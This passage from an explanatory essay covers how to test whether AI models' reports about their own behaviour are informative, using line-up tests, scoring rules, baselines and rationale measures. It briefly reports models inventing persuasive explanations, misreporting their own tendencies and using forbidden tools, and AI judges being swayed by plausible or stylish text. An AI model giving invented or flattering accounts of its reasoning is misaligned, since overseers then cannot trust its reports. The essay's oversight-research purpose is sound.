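Training a model to describe how it generally behaves raises a further problem. Suppose the purchasing model abandons its recommendation in 30% of the cases where a buyer objects, and its developer wants it to report this rate accurately.

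1. The developer measures the rate and trains the model to answer "30%".
2. The same weights produce the model's recommendations and its reports, so the training also changes its conduct. It now gives way in 45% of cases.
3. The model still answers "30%". Compared with the record used for training, the answer is perfect. Compared with the model's present conduct, it is 15 points too low.
4. The developer measures the new rate, returns to the original model and trains it to answer "45%". This version gives way in 42% of cases, so the error is 3 points.

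If *b(x)* is the rate at which the model gives way after learning to report *x*, its report is accurate only when

$$b(x) = x$$

The invented figures follow the rule *b(x)* = 51 − 0.2*x*, with rates in percentage points. A third round would reduce the error to 0.6 points, and the process would settle at 42.5%. But if changing the reported rate by one point changed the model's behavior by more than one point, the error would grow with each round.

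Blandfort and Pawar ran one round of such training on four models. They used yes-or-no questions in which agreeing with some behaviour sometimes meant answering "yes" and sometimes "no". A model with a habit of saying yes will seem to endorse the behaviour more under the first wording. The difference in endorsement between the two wordings varies by model, so general knowledge of AI is little help in predicting it. Blandfort and Pawar trained each model to state how many out of 100 similar questions it would answer with "yes", and tested it on 40 categories of question it had not seen in training. The table shows how closely each model's forecasts correlated with its behaviour.

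| Model | Before training | After training, with its old behaviour | After training, with its new behaviour | Average change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.17 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.12 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.27 |

Training improved all four models' forecasts of their own behaviour. Gemma and DeepSeek barely changed their behaviour, so it made little difference whether the researchers compared the forecasts with behaviour from before or after training. Qwen changed more, and its forecasts matched its old behaviour better than its new behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar report the same for Llama, which changed most, but their figures for Llama show the opposite, and the two numbers may have been swapped. Only Qwen therefore clearly shows this pattern.

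A change in behaviour can also make a model's forecasts of itself more accurate without any gain in self-knowledge. After the same training, Gemma's forecasts of its own demographic bias improved by 0.41. But a forecast of Gemma's bias based only on other models' behaviour also improved, by 0.12, because Gemma had become more like them. The gain in self-knowledge is therefore at most 0.29.

Li and colleagues trained a copy of the model to explain the original, so the training did not change the model being explained. An overseer could do the same, using the original for purchasing and the copy for explanations. The explanations would then come from a separate model, though one unusually similar to the original, and the copy would need new training whenever the developer updated the original.

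### Single answers and general tendencies

Blandfort and Pawar repeated Binder and colleagues' training on four models and found that models can learn to predict their individual answers without getting much better at forecasting their general tendencies, such as how often they give in to users.

| Model | Accuracy in predicting single answers | Correlation of forecasts with general tendencies |
|---|---|---|
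| Llama-3.3-70B | 45.8% → 73.6% | 0.18 → 0.19 |
| Qwen3-30B | 34.2% → 70.2% | 0.13 → 0.20 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 52.9% → 64.7% | 0.03 → −0.03 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.2% → 71.4% | 0.02 → 0.04 |

Training on rates did not generalize reliably either. When the models saw the exact test items, the training raised the correlation between Gemma's forecasts of its forbidden tool use and its actual use from 0.12 to 0.72, but lowered Llama's from 0.51 to −0.13. A developer who tested only Gemma might have thought the training had solved the problem.

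Training may therefore help a model answer "Would you still recommend A if I preferred B?" about a particular comparison, at least when the answer is short and the training covered similar questions. It can also help a model admit that it broke an instruction. None of these experiments produced a model that gave generally reliable answers to "How often do you give in to buyers?", and OpenAI's confessions did a poor job of explaining why the model had acted as it did.

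Some evidence suggests that models can describe their broader tendencies. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* mentions an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned models to write insecure code, and the models then described their code as insecure. But habits that researchers deliberately train into a model may be much easier for it to describe than habits that emerge unnoticed from ordinary training, which are the ones overseers mostly need to know about.

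The successful methods all rewarded reports for matching something outside them, such as a recorded answer, the result of an experiment or evidence in the main response. A developer training a model to report its feelings accurately would have nothing comparable to check against, and would have to reward reports for sounding convincing. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, training on human feedback made models better at convincing people that their answers were correct, but not better at answering correctly.

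## How to design an evaluation that a vague answer cannot pass

Each test described so far blocks some of the ways an uninformative report can score well, but not all of them. A report may improve predictions only because it contains what any model would report, and a report full of precise details may be entirely invented. An overseer therefore has to combine the tests to find out whether a model's reports are worth reading.

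Suppose the purchasing office wants to know whether its model's explanations identify what made it switch its recommendation to supplier B. The office sets up comparisons in which the conversation mentions four details in B's favour: a lower price, faster delivery, a longer warranty and the buyer's stated preference. It reruns each comparison with one detail removed at a time to find out which detail the switch depended on. It keeps only the comparisons where exactly one detail was decisive, so it knows the right explanation for each. The evaluation then has six steps.

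| Step | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|
| 1. Decide in advance what would count as wrong | Giving credit to a reply that could never be wrong |
| 2. Measure how well judges do without a report | Giving a report credit for an easy guess |
| 3. Ask the same question about AI models in general | Mistaking common knowledge for self-knowledge |
| 4. Swap reports between models or cases | Accepting a report that fits many cases equally well |
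| 5. Score each claim for truth and specificity together | Rewarding safe remarks or precise inventions |
| 6. Estimate the best score that noise allows | Dismissing good reports because the measurements are poor |

### Deciding what would count as wrong

Once judges know which detail was decisive, they can read almost any reply as a correct account of it. They therefore need a scoring rule before anyone reads the explanations. An explanation is right if it singles out the decisive detail and wrong if it singles out another. An answer that singles out no detail, such as "I weighed several factors", gets no credit.

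The office also has to fix the number of cases, the method of analysis and the pass mark. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) describes a strict procedure with three sets of questions. The first is for developing a measure, the second is for settling the remaining choices, and the third is for the final test, which the researcher analyses only once. Otherwise, a researcher can keep trying new measures until one happens to give a good result.

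Eftekharizadeh argues that failing the test shows only that the claim is "not established" by the method used. If the office's model fails, its explanations may still be informative with a different prompt or on a different question.

### Finding the lowest and highest possible scores

To interpret a score, the office needs to know how well judges would do without the explanation. They might guess the decisive detail from the conversation alone, for example because B costs half as much as A. They should write down that guess before they see the explanation, as volunteers did in Hong and Roth's study.

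Babu, Yamshchikov and Shpilman (2026), in *The Quine Test*, show how much this baseline can matter. They had ten models write descriptions of themselves, then gave each description to other models as instructions. They scored how closely those models' answers to 110 choices between two options matched the answers of the model that wrote the description, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| What answered the questions | Agreement with the author |
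|---|---|
| Another model, without the description | About 0.89 |
| Another model, with the description | No higher on average |
| Another model, with a list of the author's answers | 0.955 to 0.960 |
| A fresh copy of the author, without the description | 0.979 |

Without the first row, agreement of nearly 0.9 would look like evidence that the descriptions worked. In one pairing, agreement fell from 0.886 to 0.831 when the second model read the first model's description of itself.

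The third row is a positive control, a test with material known to be informative. It shows that the other models could reproduce an author's choices when the text contained the necessary information. They could also use a general description. When the researchers assigned a model a set of preferences, its self-description conveyed them almost as well as the original instructions did. Babu and colleagues note that an ordinary self-description could be accurate and still not contain enough information to reproduce a model's choices.

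For the generic control, the office asks which of the four details would influence a capable AI assistant in general. The model's explanations have to identify the decisive detail more often than the answers to this question do. Most of the forecasts that Blandfort and Pawar collected failed this kind of test.

A control should be produced in the same way as the result it is compared with. Eftekharizadeh looked for a pattern in models' activations that represented a misleading hint, then altered it to see whether the models' explanations depended on it. In one model, this had more effect than altering a random pattern. But altering a pattern found by the same procedure from scrambled labels produced 61% to 76% of the effect, so most of the effect did not depend on which hint the model had seen. For the same reason, the office should request its generic answers in the same format and at the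 same length as the explanations.

The last row of the table above gives the ceiling on agreement. A fresh copy of a model doesn't always make the same choices, so nobody should expect a description to produce perfect agreement. The office can estimate its own ceiling by simulating measurement errors, as Blandfort and Pawar did. For example, if the reruns identify the wrong detail 10% of the time, even perfectly accurate explanations will seem wrong in about 10% of cases.

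### The line-up test

Swapping reports between cases shows whether a report is specific to its case. Researchers can do this by counting how often a report's main claim appears in reports on other cases. They don't need two complete experiments, as in the swap by Mayne and colleagues, where most of the prediction gain survived. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) studied several models, each associated with a different word. For one group of models, the word "book" appeared in 40% of the descriptions of models associated with some other word. Even if it had appeared in every description of the right model, the likelihood ratio would have been only 2.5.

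A line-up test extends this idea by asking a judge to read one report and pick which of several cases it came from. If the researchers choose the real case at random from four candidates, a judge who learns nothing from the report will be right one time in four. Fluency gives a report no advantage, because it doesn't favour any of the cases.

The best-known predecessor of this test is an experiment on astrologers. Carlson described it in a 1983 preprint, *Double-Blind Test of Astrology*, and *Nature* published it in 1985 as *A double-blind test of astrology*. Astrologers received a chart of the sky at a volunteer's birth and three sets of results from the California Personality Inventory, a standard personality test. One set belonged to the volunteer and the other two to people chosen at random. The astrologers had to choose the set that best matched the chart.

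Carlson worked out the design with astrologers, who agreed that it was fair and predicted that their colleagues would be right at least half the time. If the astrologers were only guessing, they would be right one third of the time. Neither Carlson nor the participating astrologers knew which code number belonged to which volunteer. Carlson also decided in advance that a result would count against either prediction if it was at least 2.5 standard deviations away from it.

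The astrologers returned 116 matchings and were right in 34% of them, with a standard error of 4.4 percentage points, well below the 50% they had predicted. They had also rated how well each personality fitted the chart, from 1 to 10. They gave most of their first choices about an 8, and rated the correct ones about the same as the incorrect ones.

The experiment is strong evidence against the astrologers' prediction, but it can't rule out a small effect, such as a true success rate of 40%. The astrologers also ranked the correct personality last only 25% of the time, which is about two standard errors below chance but not enough to be significant under Carlson's rule.

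In another part of the experiment, 34% of 83 volunteers correctly picked out their own horoscope reading from three. Carlson drew no conclusion from this because volunteers also couldn't reliably recognise their own personality test results. Either they didn't know themselves well enough or they couldn't interpret the results, so they might have failed to recognise an accurate horoscope too.

Researchers have since used related tests on image classifiers. In *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), people saw a photo of a bird and four explanations, each giving a model's evidence for a different species, and picked the explanation they thought belonged to the true species. *HIVE* (2021) tested whether people could use explanations to distinguish correct predictions from incorrect ones. These tests show whether explanations help people find the right answer. But a judge comparing several explanations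 may choose the best-written one, so an overseer worried about persuasive text should instead give the judge one report and several cases.

### A worked line-up

Suppose the purchasing office prepares 200 line-ups, each with four comparisons of the same suppliers. All four comparisons mention a price, a delivery time, a warranty and the buyer's preference, but a different detail decided each one. A judge sees a description of all four, including the decisive details, and the model's explanation of one comparison chosen at random.

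The judges rate the explanations 4.3 out of 5 for informativeness on average, but match only 56 of the 200 (28%) to the right comparison. Chance is 25%, with a standard error of:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25 \times 0.75}{200}} \approx 0.03$$

The result is only about one standard error above chance. Judges who were guessing would get at least 56 matches nearly one time in five. Despite the explanations' high ratings, there is no detectable information in them about their cases.

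A small amount of information could still have gone undetected. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 22% to 34%. Suppose a share *s* of the explanations identify their case with certainty and judges guess the rest. The expected match rate is then

$$s + \frac{1-s}{4}$$

At 28%, *s* is 4%, and at the top of the interval it is about 12%, so the office can't rule out that one explanation in eight is useful. The office would have needed 61 matches to get a result that guessing would produce less than 5% of the time.

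The office should mix in some explanations written by a person who knows the decisive detail. If judges match nearly all of these, they understand the task, and the poor result comes from the model's explanations. If they fail on these too, the office can't tell whether the judges or the model's explanations caused the poor result, which is the same problem Carlson had with the volunteers.

The office should also check for clues that reveal which comparison an explanation belongs to. An explanation that mentions "the 14% discount" may identify its comparison without showing that the discount affected the decision. For a similar reason, Carlson's experiment barred astrologers from mentioning star signs in their readings. *The Astrotest*, another matching experiment, had sceptics try to match the material before the astrologers did, and found no sign of hidden clues. The office could remove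 figures from the explanations and have someone who doesn't know the decisive details try to match each explanation to its comparison.

### Scoring one claim at a time

A line-up gives each report a single verdict, so a useful claim can hide a false one. The office can find out more by splitting explanations into separate claims, much as *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* checks outputs against small units of information. It should also have judges assess claims from different reports in random order. Carlson asked volunteers to compare horoscope readings section by section, but they ranked nearly every section of their favourite reading first. He discarded those ratings because one section may have influenced the next.

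As with activation readers, scoring only truth would reward vagueness and scoring only specificity would reward invention, but one rule can take account of both. Let *p* be the confidence that the model attaches to a claim, and *q* the share of comparable cases in which the claim would be true. The claim earns

$$\log_2\frac{p}{q} \text{ if true, and } \log_2\frac{1-p}{1-q} \text{ if false.}$$

If the model has no information beyond the general rate, it should state that rate as its confidence, which earns zero. "I don't know" therefore also earns zero. Under this rule, a model gets its highest average score by stating its real confidence.

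Suppose that in the supplier case each of the four details is decisive equally often, so *q* is 25% for a claim that a particular detail was decisive. At 90% confidence, such a claim earns 1.85 points if true and loses 2.91 if false. Suppose also that the model takes price into account in 95% of comparisons. The table shows how four invented models would score.

| What the model claims | Claims that are true | Average score per case |
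|---|---|---|
| "I took price into account" (95% confidence) | 95% | 0 |
| A decisive detail, named at random (90% confidence) | 25% | −1.72 |
| A decisive detail, usually the right one (90% confidence) | 90% | +1.37 |
| The same, but "I don't know" in half the cases | 90% | +0.69 |

Ranking the models by the share of their claims that are true would put the vague one first. The penalty for errors stops the model that names details at random from beating the vague one, and that model would score higher if it admitted that it doesn't know.

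Under this rule, a false claim made with 100% confidence would lose infinitely many points, so the office has to cap confidence at, say, 95%. If the model makes an unqualified claim without giving a confidence figure, the office has to assign one and tell the model in advance what it will be. The office also needs an independent way to decide whether each claim is true. It has one for the decisive details, but it would not have one for a claim about a feeling.

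Using such criteria to train a model is harder. Bauer and colleagues tried rewarding an activation oracle for answers that were specific, falsifiable and different when the activations came from another context. The oracle improved on some tests and got worse on others. They concluded that the main obstacle was getting a language model to distinguish good answers from bad ones, even when it was given explicit criteria.

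A claim can also be specific, true and irrelevant. "The buyer's second message was shorter than the first" might fit only one comparison in a hundred, but it doesn't show why the model switched. The office should therefore award points only for claims about the question it chose in step 1. Similarly, the candidates in a line-up should differ only in what the overseer wants to know.

### Measuring new information in a written reason

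Researchers have also tried to measure how much information a rationale (a written reason for an answer) contains without judging each claim. *REV* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2022) compares a rationale with a deliberately empty one that only combines the question and the answer. For a question about where to keep mushrooms fresh, the empty rationale is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator."

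They train one language model to predict the answer from the empty rationale, and another to predict it from the empty rationale and the real one together. The score is

$$\text{REV} = \log P(\text{answer} \mid \text{rationale, empty rationale}) - \log P(\text{answer} \mid \text{empty rationale})$$

A positive REV score means the rationale adds information supporting the answer, zero means it adds nothing, and a negative score means it doesn't support the answer. In the researchers' own tests, older measures based on accuracy gave the empty rationales high scores, while REV gave them low ones.

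Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) object in *RORA* that the empty rationale already contains the answer, so the real one may add little. Their alternative, also called RORA, has three stages. A small model first finds the words that reveal the answer. Another model then writes versions of each rationale in which those words fit different answers. Finally, the researchers train a model to predict the answer equally well from all versions, so that it can't rely on the revealing words. The RORA score is how much this model's prediction improves on one made from the question alone.

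They compared the measures on true-or-false questions such as whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. The relevant facts included "People can ride horses."

| Rationale | RORA | REV | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant facts | 0.115 | −0.038 | 0.138 |
| Relevant facts and the answer | 0.119 | 0.145 | 0.406 |
| Question and answer combined | 0.043 | −0.005 | 0.376 |
| Answer only | 0.038 | 0.147 | 0.406 |

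The columns use different scales, so only the order within each one matters. Only RORA scored the two rationales with relevant facts above the two without. It also ranked rationales from four language models in the same order as human raters. But Jiang and colleagues, who developed RORA, also designed this comparison, just as REV's developers designed theirs, so neither is an independent test.

Later measures are simpler but easier to satisfy. *Chart-RVR* (2025) uses a large model to calculate how much a rationale raises the probability of the right answer, but the formula does not discount a rationale that restates the answer. In *Believing without Seeing* (2025), GPT-4o lists any new information in a rationale, and one item is enough to count the rationale as informative. The paper separately checks whether the rationale is plausible and fits the image.

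Length may affect these measures too. *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (2025) found a correlation of 0.895 across seven data sets between the average length of rationales and the usable information in them. However, the rationales in five of the seven had almost no usable information, so the correlation depends heavily on the other two.

These measures can identify an empty rationale, but they can't show that a rationale is faithful. REV can give a positive score even to a rationale for a wrong answer. If the office's model invented a detailed argument for supplier B, the argument could add information in favour of B without having influenced the recommendation.

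### Finding the odd one out

When a report fails a test, it may be badly written, or there may have been no clear pattern to describe. Intrusion tests help distinguish these possibilities because they don't need a written explanation. Sparse autoencoders, for example, break a model's activations down into thousands of separate features. Researchers usually have a language model describe each feature in a sentence, then test the description. Paulo and Belrose (2026) used an intrusion test instead in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*.

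Paulo and Belrose asked judges to find the odd one out among five short texts, four that activated a feature and one that did not. People were right 64% of the time on average across 105 features, compared with 20% for guessing. Claude Sonnet 3.5's scores on the features had a correlation of 0.83 with the human scores. The human judges were the two researchers, who knew the method well, so other people might do worse.

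The purchasing office could adapt this by removing the final recommendations from five conversations, four in which the model gave way to a buyer and one in which it did not, and asking judges to find the exception. If they can, the conversations contain a visible pattern, and a useful report should help judges find the exception more often. If they can't, the cause may be absent from the text, or the model's behaviour may have no simple pattern.

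### When the judge is also an AI

Having people judge hundreds of reports is expensive, so many researchers use language models instead. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, tested 14 of these model judges on questions about images such as medical scans and charts. They kept each answer the same and changed only its explanation.

| What came with the wrong answer | Average share of wrong answers rejected |
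|---|---|
| No explanation | 42.4% |
| Ordinary justification | 29.7% |
| Chain of thought | 28.6% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% |

The judges also rejected fewer right answers when they saw explanations, so their overall accuracy fell by less than two points. An overall score would have hidden the problem, as it can with human judges. Explanations with no details about the question instead made judges slightly more likely to reject an answer. These AI judges therefore seem better at resisting empty text than at detecting plausible falsehoods. Two of the newer models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations, although Luna rejected fewer on a separate set of questions.

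Style can also outweigh content. In *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) had AI judges score research ideas, including "hollow" versions that were persuasively worded but had no substance. The judges scored the more substantive version higher in only 50.4% of pairs, though this isn't quite the same as guessing because ties counted as failures. The figure rose to 75.9% when a separate model identified the writing style and warned the judge about it.

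*Judging the Judges* (2026) compared plain text with the same content formatted with headings and lists. On 30 pairs, two people preferred the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while four of the five AI judges preferred it 73% to 97% of the time. Asking a judge for its reasons is unlikely to reveal such preferences. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) describes judges that made consistent decisions for reasons they did not acknowledge.

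An office that uses AI judges should give them line-ups instead of asking them how informative a report is. All the reports should be in the same plain format, and the line-ups should include empty reports and fluent false ones. The office should also have people judge a sample of the same line-ups.

### Questions for an overseer with one report

An overseer with a single report and no laboratory can't measure a likelihood ratio, but can still ask:

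1. What could happen that would show this statement to be wrong? If nothing could, it deserves no weight.
2. Would the model probably have written the same thing if the opposite were true?
3. What does a fresh conversation produce when the question is about "a capable AI assistant" in general? If the answer is much the same, the report may not be about this model.
4. What did I expect before reading the report, and which of my predictions has it changed?
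5. Which single claim matters most to my decision, and can I check it by changing one detail and running the model again?
6. Did my question allow the model to answer "I don't know"?
7. Could I ask for a comparison instead of a general assurance? Blandfort and Pawar's models forecast their behaviour somewhat better, with a correlation of +0.22, when choosing which of two situations was riskier than when estimating a rate, though this may reflect general knowledge of AI.
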